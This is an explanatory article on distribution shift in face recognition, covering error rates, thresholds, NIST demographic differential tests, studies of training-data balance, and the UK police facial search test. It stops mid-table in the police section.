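# Distribution shift in deployed face recognition and other biometric systems

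## How face recognition works and what the i.i.d. assumption promises

Face recognition uses software to decide whether photographs of faces show the same person. It is a branch of biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily characteristics such as voices, fingerprints and irises. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system about fifty years ago for his doctoral thesis. It located landmarks on the face, such as the corner of the mouth, and compared their positions. Neural networks became the dominant method in the mid-2010s. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, gives an estimate that 131 million Americans use the technology every day, for instance to unlock phones and banking apps. Police forces, border agencies and shops also use it, often on people who have not agreed to it and are not facing the camera.

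Developers and testing bodies cannot measure a system's error rate on future data, so they measure it on people and images they already have. Operators then rely on that rate for different people and different cameras. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of data in training or testing and the distribution in use. Whether the measured error rate still holds after a shift depends on what has changed and which part of the system the change affects.

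### From photograph to decision

OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, includes a small but complete face recognition program, which Wang and Feng describe in *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition*. The program passes two photographs through two neural networks. The first network detects each face and returns a box and the coordinates of five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The program uses these to align and crop the face. The second network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face (a stored embedding is also called a template). The program then computes a similarity score from the two embeddings and classifies the faces as the same identity if the score is at least 0.363, a fixed threshold, and as different identities otherwise.

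The score in this program is the cosine similarity, the typical choice in current systems. If g(x) is the embedding of photograph x, the score for two photographs x and x′ is

s(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The system therefore depends on g, which is learned in training. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers collect labelled photographs of K people and train a network to name the person in each photograph. If the network does this well, its second-to-last layer produces numbers that are closer together for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The developers keep those numbers as the embedding and no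 longer need the last layer, which names people.

Voice and fingerprint systems use different sensors and networks from face recognition but have the same basic structure. The international standard for testing them, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), divides every biometric system into capture, signal processing, storage, comparison and decision.

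A similarity score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show one person. Similarity scores are not probabilities of a match, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit to it. Each developer chooses a scale, with some using 0 to 1 and others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a particular algorithm, and often only for a particular version of it. To set the threshold, somebody calibrates the algorithm by running many comparisons with known answers and picking the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on them.

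### Two tasks and four error rates

In verification, the software compares two samples, such as a traveller's live image and passport photograph, and decides whether they show the same person. In identification, it compares one sample, the probe, with an enrolled collection of people, the gallery, and returns anyone whose score reaches the threshold. A watch list is a gallery of people someone is looking for.

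A comparison is mated if both samples come from one person and non-mated if they come from two people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that score below it. In identification, errors are counted per search. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return any candidate at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the correct person at or above the threshold.

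Suppose a tester runs 1,000 mated and 100,000 non-mated comparisons and counts the errors at three thresholds. The counts below are invented, but their pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Mated pairs below it | FNMR | Non-mated pairs at or above it | FMR | FPIR for a gallery of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 1% | 500 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 0.40 | 30 | 3% | 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 80 | 8% | 10 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

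Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 cuts false matches by a factor of fifty but makes false non-matches eight times as common. The two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold removes both kinds of error, and moving it reduces one kind while increasing the other. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) uses the degree of this overlap as the basic measure of accuracy.

The last column shows why identification is the harder task. A search for someone who is absent from a gallery of N people contains N chances of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, then

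FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At a threshold of 0.40, the false match rate is one in a thousand, but 63% of such searches return a stranger. The FNIR does not grow in the same way. It stays close to the FNMR as long as the software compares the probe with every entry and returns every entry that scores at or above the threshold.

Operators of real systems choose much stricter thresholds than these. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, as of the end of March 2026, the best algorithm in NIST's test on pairs of mugshots missed about one mated pair in 500 with the threshold set for one false match in a million. The results depend heavily on this setting. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software at the default threshold of 80%, the software matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied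 that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement. The ACLU answered that a product with inaccurate defaults and little guidance is itself a danger.

Some systems apply no threshold and return a fixed number of the most similar people in the gallery, such as twenty, for a human to look through. NIST considers this suitable for a police investigation after the event. Every search returns somebody, whether or not the right person is in the gallery, which is why ISO/IEC notes that the FPIR has no meaning for these systems.

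### What the assumption buys

An error rate from a test is a count over a sample. To treat it as a forecast one needs an assumption about how the sample relates to what comes later, and the usual one is the i.i.d. assumption: training, test and deployment data are independent draws from one and the same distribution ("i.i.d." abbreviates "independent and identically distributed"). Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, state it formally for inputs x with correct labels y. Independence means that the joint probability of the samples is a product,

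p(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = p(x₁, y₁) · p(x₂, y₂) · … · p(xₙ, yₙ)

and identical distribution means that the same p governs the training data and the test data. For a deployed system the same p has to govern the data in use as well.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes the empirical risk, the average error over a sample, from the risk, the expected error over the whole distribution. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the empirical risk converges on the risk as the sample grows, and we can calculate the likely size of the remaining gap. A false non-match rate of 8% on 1,000 independent mated comparisons has a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6.3% and 9.7%. With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.09 points.

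But the true rate in that sentence is the rate on the distribution the test data came from. If the system is used on a different distribution, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, and the standard error does not reflect the mismatch. There is no general remedy because, as the textbook points out, learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the two distributions are related.

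The ISO/IEC standard for biometric testing distinguishes three kinds of test, which differ in how closely they match real use. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on a stored collection of samples. A scenario evaluation has a recruited test crew use a prototype or simulated application. An operational evaluation measures a system in its actual environment, with the people it is intended for. The i.i.d. assumption is most plausible for operational evaluations, but most published accuracy figures for face recognition, including the NIST figures quoted here, come from technology evaluations.

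Even switching from one research dataset to another breaks the i.i.d. assumption. In *Dataset Bias Exposed in Face Verification*, López-López, Pardo and colleagues (2021) studied face verification on mobile devices. They enrolled the device's owner from a few images taken in the conditions of use, and drew the training images of strangers from one of six public datasets. Performance dropped whenever training and testing used different datasets, though the size of the drop depended strongly on the kind of features the method extracted.

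### Strangers, compared in pairs

Textbook classification makes what Zhang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that every sample in training and in use belongs to one of k classes the designers fixed beforehand. Face recognition departs from this on purpose, since the system has to work on the traveller at the gate, who was almost certainly not in the training set. It can do so because the features that separate people in the training set from one another also separate most other people. "The same distribution" can therefore only mean people from the same population, whom the system photographs and compares in the same way.

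Testing a face recognition network on people who were also in its training data inflates its measured accuracy. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, compared networks trained on equal-sized subsets of one popular training collection, only some of which shared people with the test sets. Overlap raised measured accuracy, especially on the harder test sets, but the average increase was modest, about one percentage point at most.

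The effect of having the same people in the training and test data is much larger at strict thresholds. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained on WebFace42M, a collection of about two million people, using another collection, MS1MV3. An automatic search flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M. When the researchers removed the flagged people from the test without changing the network, the false non-match rate rose by a factor of 3.6 at a false match rate of one in 10,000 and by a factor of 13.9 at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

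Training pushes the embeddings of the training people apart, so the highest non-mated scores among them are lower than they would be among strangers. A tester who calibrates on those scores sets the threshold too low, so few mated pairs fail in the test. In use, the same threshold would let through more false matches between strangers than the tester planned for. The multipliers come from an extreme case, with nearly nine people in ten flagged, and should not be applied to benchmarks where the overlap is a tenth of that. Still, they show that a test can violate the i.i.d. assumption before the system is deployed.

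The other peculiarity is that the thing to classify is a pair of samples. The input x is two photographs, and the label y records whether the pair is mated. In the notation of Therezien and colleagues, X and X′ are two images and Y and Y′ the identities in them, so that at threshold t

FMR(t) = P( s(X, X′) ≥ t | Y ≠ Y′ )

The score can depend on properties of both images and both people, such as age, hair colour or resolution. Writing z and z′ for these properties, the false match rate becomes a weighted average,

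FMR(t) = Σ w(z, z′) · FMR(t | z, z′)

where w(z, z′) is the share of non-mated comparisons with that combination of properties. The FNMR has the same form, with weights for the mated comparisons. (Comparisons that share a person are also not independent of one another, so a test contains less information than its number of pairs suggests.) This way of writing the rate makes plain what a shift can do. The network and the threshold may stay exactly as they were, and the rate will still change if the weights change or if combinations turn up that the test never contained.

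### What can change in a pair

Four parts of the distribution of pairs can shift, separately or together.

The people in the test may differ from the target population in age, sex or region of birth, and the network may separate some groups less well than others. A strict threshold sits in the far tail of the non-mated scores, so even a small shift of the whole distribution can multiply the false matches. The software usually cannot compensate because, as NIST observes, a system has one fixed threshold and cannot adjust it to the person in the probe photograph.

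Accuracy also depends on how the system captures people's faces. ISO/IEC separates channel effects, which come from the sensor and the transmission, from presentation effects, which come from how the person faces the sensor, such as the angle of the head. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the algorithm that does best on mugshots misses one person in 500 on those images, but about one in 30 when the gallery holds visa photographs and the probe comes from a kiosk. Surveillance cameras capture faces in much less controlled conditions than either of these settings.

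An algorithm has no single error rate, because its accuracy also depends on the time between the two samples and the kinds of images compared. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports recent NIST rankings with separate categories for mugshots taken twelve or more years apart, visa photographs against border photographs, border photographs against kiosk images, and heads turned by 45 degrees or more.

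The OpenCV program shows how capture conditions and the passage of time affect a single network. Wang and Feng list a different threshold for each of five test sets, including 0.363 for LFW, a set of news photographs; 0.277 for AgeDB-30, which pairs photographs taken decades apart; and 0.212 for CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles. Accuracy is 99.6% on LFW and about 95% on each of the other two. The sample code applies 0.363 to everything, so on profile photographs it will reject mated pairs that the lower CFP-FP threshold would accept.

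The last part, who is compared with whom, is the easiest to overlook because it can change even when the photographs don't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two strangers of the same sex, similar age and the same region of birth falsely match once in 10,000 comparisons, and that all other pairs of strangers do so once in a million. In a test on random pairs, 5% of which are similar in this way, the FMR is 0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.95 × 0.000001, or about six in a million. In a deployment where every comparison is between similar strangers, it is one in 10,000, about seventeen times higher. NIST advises measuring the FMR on pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

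In identification, each probe is compared with the people in a gallery, so its chance of a false match depends on the gallery's makeup. NIST's demographic test searches a gallery of 349,746 people in which the largest group is nearly nine times the size of the smallest, and a probe from a large group has more chances of a false match. NIST therefore cautions that its table of false positive rates does not generalize to other galleries. Amazon made a similar argument against the ACLU, saying that if people of colour were over-represented among the mugshots, members of Congress of colour would get more false matches for that reason alone.

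### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine learning's standard vocabulary for distribution shift applies to biometrics if x is a pair of samples and y is whether the pair is mated. Let q be the distribution in the test and p the distribution in use.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, so p(x) ≠ q(x), but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, so p(y | x) = q(y | x). New populations, new cameras, longer gaps between images and changes in which strangers the system compares are mainly covariate shifts. For example, a kiosk image and a visa photograph of the same traveller are a mated pair even if the kiosk's lighting is bad, but the network is less reliable on such pairs.

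Covariate shift can be corrected by weighting each test example by p(x)/q(x), so that the weighted test sample matches the distribution in use. In the invented example above, similar strangers made up 5% of the test but make up all of the deployment, so they get a weight of 20 and the others get zero. The corrected FMR is one in 10,000, which matches the rate in deployment. The method needs enough test examples of every kind of pair that occurs in use. Where q(x) is zero and p(x) is not, the weight is infinite, so a test with no kiosk images cannot be reweighted to estimate the error rate at kiosks.

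Label shift, also called prior shift, is the converse. A change in who is compared with whom alters the share of mated pairs, so p(y) ≠ q(y), but mated and non-mated pairs each look as they did before, so p(x | y) = q(x | y). The four error rates are each defined within mated or within non-mated cases, so a pure label shift does not change them. It does change the probability that a match is correct. For example, a watch-list system might have an FPIR of 0.1% and an FNIR of 10%. In a test of 100,000 searches, half of them for people on the list, it returns 45,000 correct matches and 50 false ones. On a street where 100,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the list, it returns 9 correct matches and about 100 false ones. The error rates are the same in both cases, but the share of matches that are correct falls from 99.9% to 8%.

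Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x). It is rare in biometrics as long as the question is whether two samples come from one person, since that fact does not depend on convention. It can arise when people use the same scores to answer a different question. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) contains pairs of different people to whom a commercial matcher gave high scores, although none reached the study's twin-derived level of resemblance. Using recognition scores to find lookalikes changes the correct answer for the same photographs. Concept shift also arises when nobody updates a watch list. After a warrant lapses, a passer-by matches the stored photograph as well as before, but "stop this person" is now the wrong output. Monitoring the inputs or the scores will not reveal such a change, because they look the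 same as before.

All these examples are natural shift, which nobody designed to make the system fail. In adversarial shift, someone chooses inputs to make the system fail, for instance by wearing a disguise. The ISO/IEC standard does not cover people who deliberately try to subvert a system, so error rates measured under it do not measure how often such people succeed.

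## Training on one population and matching another: the NIST demographic tests

Developers train face recognition networks on the photographs they can get, usually of people with many pictures online. Operators then use those networks on travellers, suspects and customers from other populations. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, report that MS1MV3, a public training collection of about 5 million images, is 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian. Vendors generally do not disclose such figures for their own collections. A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity or region of birth. NIST began publishing measurements of these differentials in 2017 and published its largest study of them in 2019.

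### The 2019 study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests of 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Recognition algorithms compare two photographs. Much of the public debate at the time rested on two studies of a different task, guessing a person's sex from a single photograph, in which the software did badly on Black women.

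The photographs came from four collections used by the US government: police mugshots, photographs of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers taken at the border. The first three mostly meet portrait standards, but the border pictures do not, because officers have little time and no control over the surroundings. Mugshot records include the person's race, while the other records include only country of birth. The researchers therefore limited their analysis of those other records to 24 countries, in seven regions, that have seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

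For its main test of false matches, NIST compared 442,019 application photographs with 441,517 photographs of other people, about 195 billion non-mated comparisons, using each of 126 verification algorithms. It had already set each algorithm's threshold on a separate set of 93 million non-mated pairs of US mugshots, aiming for a false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000, and it kept that threshold fixed, as nearly all operators do. Many academic studies instead choose a new threshold for each group so that every group has the same FMR, and then compare the false non-match rates (FNMRs). This hides the differences in FMR that a fixed threshold produces.

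One of the more accurate algorithms, from Imperial College London, had a false match rate (FMR) close to the target, 0.000046, on same-sex pairs of Polish people. Its FMR on same-sex pairs of Vietnamese people was 0.0024, about fifty times as high. Across the algorithms, FMRs often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. They were usually highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

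False non-match rates (FNMRs) usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the ranking of the groups depended on the type of photograph. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest FNMR, and Asian and American Indian people had higher rates. When the researchers compared application photographs with border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest FNMRs. Grother and colleagues attribute this reversal to image quality. Pairs of good application photographs produced so few false non-matches that the researchers found differences between groups hard to measure.

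### The current tables

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* is a web page, last updated on 5 March 2025, that tabulates results for the verification algorithms in its ongoing evaluation. The false match rate (FMR) table covers 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each algorithm has one threshold, set for an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. Each non-mated pair consists of good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. In the 2019 study, the FMR within each country was more than ten times as high for pairs of the same age, sex and country as for random pairs.

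The Federation of American Scientists extracted figures for the leading algorithms from the March 2025 table. The best performer overall falsely matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rate was about one in 50 for the women and one in 15,000 for the men. Even the men's rate was about twice the nominal one in 33,000, probably because the nominal rate comes from less closely matched pairs, as it did in 2019.

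Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the FMR was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. These factors multiply to a little over 300, so a ratio in the hundreds is about what one would expect between groups that differ in all three respects. But an average over algorithms does not describe any particular product, and Grother and colleagues declined to compute such averages, likening them to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. For the best algorithm, the West African FMR was 17.4 times the Eastern European one.

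The FNMR table is based on comparisons of good portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks, and it groups people by region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists describes the variation in this table as relatively small. Its thresholds are stricter than those in the FMR table, set for an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000, so a buyer cannot expect an algorithm to achieve the FMR from one table and the FNMR from the other at the same threshold.

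NIST summarizes each algorithm's rates with several measures. Suppose four groups have FMRs of 1, 2, 10 and 50 in 100,000.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group over best group | 50 / 1 | 50 |
| Worst group over arithmetic mean | 50 / 15.75 | 3.2 |
| Worst group over geometric mean | 50 / 5.62 | 8.9 |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.95) / 4 | 0.60 |
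| Gini coefficient | ½ × 25.8 / 15.75 | 0.82 |

The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. It is a better baseline here than the arithmetic mean, because a very high rate in one group also raises the arithmetic mean. With four groups, the worst rate can never be more than four times the arithmetic mean. But a group with very few recorded false matches pulls the geometric mean down, which makes the worst group look worse.

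NIST describes the Gini coefficient as the average difference between two groups' false match rates (25.8 in 100,000 here) divided by the mean rate. The table above uses the conventional version, which also halves the result, so that 0 means equal rates and 1 means that a single group has all the false matches.

All five measures are relative, so none of them would change if a new version of the software cut every group's FMR by a factor of ten. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that a large ratio between two tiny rates may be harmless, for instance when people unlock phones. But it worries that a ratio measured on good portraits may persist or grow in harder conditions where errors are common.

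### How displaced scores multiply false matches

False match rates differ between groups even when every photograph is good. NIST says this happens when an algorithm's similarity scores are shifted for one group relative to another, and gives under-representation in the training data as a possible cause.

Training adjusts a network to tell apart the people in the training set. A facial feature that separates many of those people greatly reduces the training error and gains a large influence on the embedding, while one that mainly separates members of a small group reduces the error only slightly and gains little influence. Two strangers from the small group may therefore differ clearly in that feature and still have similar embeddings, which gives them a higher similarity score than two strangers from the large group would get. Because the threshold was set for a different mix of people,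 more of the small group's non-mated pairs reach it. In an extreme case described by the Federation of American Scientists, a network whose training set contained only one Black person would probably associate dark skin with that individual and learn nothing that distinguishes one Black person from another.

Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, prove a version of this for a simplified model. ("Zero-shot" means that the classes in use, here people, did not appear in training.) Each person is a point in a space of features, and each photograph is that point plus random noise. There are two types of people. In some directions, people of the first type differ from one another by much more than the noise and people of the second type by less than the noise. In other directions the reverse is true, and in the remaining directions both types differ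 moderately. The embedding multiplies each direction by a weight, and training chooses the weights that minimise the expected value of

y · d² + (1 − y) · (m − d)²

where d is the distance between two embeddings, y is 1 for a mated pair and 0 for a non-mated pair, and m is the distance wanted between strangers. Suppose the first type makes up more than half of the training population, and each type has a similar number of directions that favour it. The best weights then give priority to the directions that separate the first type. If the second type is in the majority after deployment, the embedding separates most people poorly. These weights are optimal for the training population, so a larger sample from the same population would not correct them.

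A small displacement is enough to produce a large ratio. Suppose that the non-mated scores of one group follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the group's mean is μ, the FMR at threshold t is

FMR = 1 − Φ(t − μ)

A threshold of 4.265 gives an FMR of 1 in 100,000. If a second group's scores have the same spread but a mean of 0.8, its FMR at the same threshold is 1 − Φ(3.465), or about 26 in 100,000. Nearly all of its non-mated pairs still score far below the threshold, and the two groups' distributions mostly overlap.

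The ratio also grows as the threshold gets stricter. With the same displacement of 0.8, the second group gets about six times as many false matches as the first at a threshold set for an FMR of 1 in 100, and about 39 times as many at one set for 1 in a million. Real scores need not be normally distributed, but if they were, the gap between one in 15,000 and one in 50 would correspond to a displacement of about 1.8 standard deviations.

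The operator could raise the threshold by 0.8 for everyone. The second group's FMR would return to 1 in 100,000 and the first group's would fall to about 1 in 5 million, but more mated pairs in both groups would score below the threshold.

If a group's embeddings are crowded together, its mated scores may be higher too, which would lower its FNMR. Grother and colleagues cite some evidence of this from work on US mugshots by the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators, in which African Americans had more false matches and fewer false non-matches than Caucasians. Grother and colleagues also found fewer false non-matches for African Americans in their own mugshot tests, though they caution that the time between photographs may have differed between groups.

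### Is the training data the cause?

The best evidence from NIST's tests is that some algorithms developed in China, including ones from Hikvision, Dahua and Yitu, had low FMRs on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian faces. All the algorithms processed the same photographs with the same labels, so the reversal must come from the algorithms. Researchers had noticed a similar pattern in 2011. But a developer's location is only a proxy for its training data, and Grother and colleagues did not train any algorithms or study causes. In NIST's announcement of the study, Grother called the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might help.

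Researchers who train their own networks can test the explanation directly. Kolla and Savadamuthu, of the identity-verification company HyperVerge, trained the same type of network on 16 datasets. Fifteen contained people from one, two, three or all four of the groups in BUPT-BalancedFace, which has 7,000 people per group. The other dataset was MS1MV3. They tested each network on 6,000 mated and 6,000 non-mated pairs per group. The table gives the percentage of pairs that five of the networks classified correctly.

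| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian only | 74.5 | 77.7 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| African only | 89.8 | 78.8 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| African, Asian and Indian | 93.6 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 94.7 |
| All four groups, balanced | 94.9 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| MS1MV3 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

Training on a single group favours that group. Training on the balanced dataset did not equalise accuracy, which was still highest on Caucasian faces. The network trained on MS1MV3 was also more accurate on Indian faces than the one trained on the balanced set, although MS1MV3 is only 2.6% Indian and contains fewer Indian faces. Much of what a network learns from one group evidently transfers to others, but the amount varies. Leaving Caucasian faces out of the balanced set lowered accuracy on Caucasian faces by about five points, while leaving African faces out lowered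 accuracy on African faces by about twelve.

Whether balanced training data helped depends on the measure. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups was nearly the same for the balanced set (1.13 points) and MS1MV3 (1.16 points). But the group with the most errors had 1.9 times as many as the group with the fewest after training on the balanced set, and 3.7 times as many after training on MS1MV3.

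These accuracies also come from thresholds chosen separately for each group, so they leave out the effect that NIST measures. Kolla and Savadamuthu came closer to it by finding, for every network and group, the cosine distance (larger means less similar) at which the FMR was 0.1%. If strangers in a group have well-separated embeddings, the system can accept pairs at a larger distance before it makes that many false matches. The permitted distance was largest for the group in the training data, and for MS1MV3 it was largest for Caucasians. With balanced training, it was similar for all four groups. Training data therefore does shift non-mated scores, as the explanation requires, and balanced training removed much of the shift even though accuracy remained unequal.

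Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tried 89 mixes of the same four groups. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 images each, so only the proportions changed. The balanced mix had an average accuracy of 74.8% and a variance of 13.5 between the groups' accuracies. With 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group, average accuracy was the same and the variance fell to 8.2. The most equal result came from a mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces, with no Caucasian or Indian faces.

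Some of the advantage of the 30% mix is probably chance, because the variance jumped irregularly between 8.2 and 14.3 among mixes that differed from the balanced one by only a few percentage points. With Gwilliam and colleagues' most accurate method, networks trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces did better on Asian faces than a network trained only on Asian faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu found the opposite with the same two datasets. Framing is a likely reason for the disagreement. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training images than in the test images, so even a dataset with equal numbers of people from each group can contain a shift in how the pictures show them. Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face first, which would have removed most of that shift.

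The pattern is similar for sex. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) trained networks on photographs of celebrities, varying the share of men from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of people and images constant. They counted how often the most similar image in a balanced gallery showed the right person. Accuracy for men and women was equal when only about 10% of the training identities were male. Accuracy dropped sharply when a group was missing from the training data, and adding more people from that group helped less once it reached about a tenth of the total. Their test returned the closest face without applying a threshold, so it does not show which mix would equalise FMRs.

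Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in appearance and photography. Hairstyles hide more of the face in some groups than in others, and lighting that suits light skin may suit dark skin less well. But developers can evidently change the size of the differential. The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their FMR ratios for region, sex and age over time, while SenseTime's had grown. Outsiders cannot tell whether the changes came from different data, different training methods or both.

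### Training for an unknown mix of people

Balancing a dataset requires the developer to know which groups matter and to have labels for them. Slavutsky and Benjamini propose a method for cases where nobody knows in advance which attribute will shift. Instead of drawing training pairs from the whole collection, they repeatedly draw a small random subset of people and form pairs within it. Small samples vary a lot in composition. If two people out of six belong to a minority, they will form the majority in one in five random subsets of three. Each subset S then acts as a small artificial population with its own mix, and training minimises

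Σ loss(S) + λ · R

where R is a penalty for unequal performance across the subsets and λ sets its weight. Embeddings that work only for the majority do badly on some subsets and incur the penalty, which pushes the network towards features that separate everyone.

Slavutsky and Benjamini report better results under shifted populations, both in simulations and on real datasets. Their measure is the probability that a mated pair is closer together than a non-mated pair, which summarises performance over all thresholds. A network could improve on this measure and still have shifted scores in the far tail, where verification systems operate. The method also needs some members of the minority in the training data, because a group absent from the data cannot appear in any subset of it.

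### Objections to the ratios

The Federation of American Scientists lists several reasons why NIST's ratios might exaggerate the differences, including wrong labels. If a person appears in the records under two names, a correct match between the two photographs counts as a false match, and such errors may be more common in some countries. They could noticeably distort a low rate. Among 1,000 people there are about 500,000 possible pairs, so an FMR of one in 15,000 means only about 33 false matches, and a few dozen duplicate records would double it. Wrong labels are a much less plausible explanation for an FMR of one in 50, at which each person would match about 20 others. They also can't explain why some Chinese algorithms had low FMRs on the same East Asian photographs that produced high FMRs for other algorithms.

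Country of birth is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, and photographs from different countries may differ in camera and lighting. Grother and colleagues chose countries with little long-distance immigration to limit the first problem. Any remaining mixture would tend to make the groups look more alike. Their mugshot test largely avoids both problems because it used recorded race and photographs taken in a single country to a common standard. It also found more false matches among American Indian, African American and Asian people. Grother and colleagues also cite a test sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security in which researchers photographed 363 adult volunteers in a laboratory, where errors in recorded identity are unlikely. False match rates for one leading commercial algorithm still varied about tenfold with age, sex and race.

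The objection about small groups is stronger. There are fewer photographs of West African women over 65 than of West Africans overall, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. The figure of 358 is therefore less reliable than the same algorithm's ratio of 17 between the two regions, which combines ten groups from each.

Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company finds differences between racial groups of a factor of about 1.5. In the normal model with an FMR of 1 in 100,000, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to a displacement of 0.09 standard deviations, and a factor of 26 to 0.8. A looser threshold could not account for the difference between the two factors, because a displacement of 0.8 still gives a factor of six at an FMR of 1 in 100.

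A better algorithm could explain it, as could random pairing or the difference between Black Americans and West Africans as populations. To see the effect of random pairing, suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population, has an FMR among its own members 23 times that of everyone else, and never matches outsiders. With random pairs, its members would have only about 2.6 times as many false matches as other people, because nine in ten of their comparisons would be with outsiders. Klare gave his figure in a personal communication, and the Federation does not describe the test behind it, so it is impossible to choose between these explanations. Grother and colleagues advise each operator to measure its own algorithm on its own images, because neither a vendor's average nor NIST's table describes the people that a particular system will compare.

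## A threshold that suited some groups: the UK Police National Database

British police forces look for unknown suspects by searching a shared gallery of faces in the Police National Database (PND), an intelligence system that went live in 2011. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police have been able to search faces since 2013, and the software was upgraded in 2021. Forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, which officers take of people they detain. The images they search with come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbell cameras and social media. The police call this retrospective facial recognition because it happens after the event.

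The Home Office tested the upgraded software, from the company Cognitec, in 2022. The software found seven times as many correct matches as before, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement.

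### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a technology evaluation, one that uses stored images. The probes showed 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. Each volunteer had posed for custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and ordinary camera pictures, and all but one had also taken selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs of about 116,000 people. Asian, Black and white women and men each accounted for about 30,000 of the photographs. ("Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.)

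NPL ran 3,513 mated searches, in which the gallery included a portrait of the volunteer, and 3,914 non-mated searches, in which it did not. With no threshold applied, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the mated searches and second in two. In the remaining search, it could not process the picture.

In a non-mated search, anyone the software returns is the wrong person. The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at five thresholds, which is the percentage of these searches that returned anyone. The last row gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the percentage of mated searches that returned the right person.

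| Person in the probe | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
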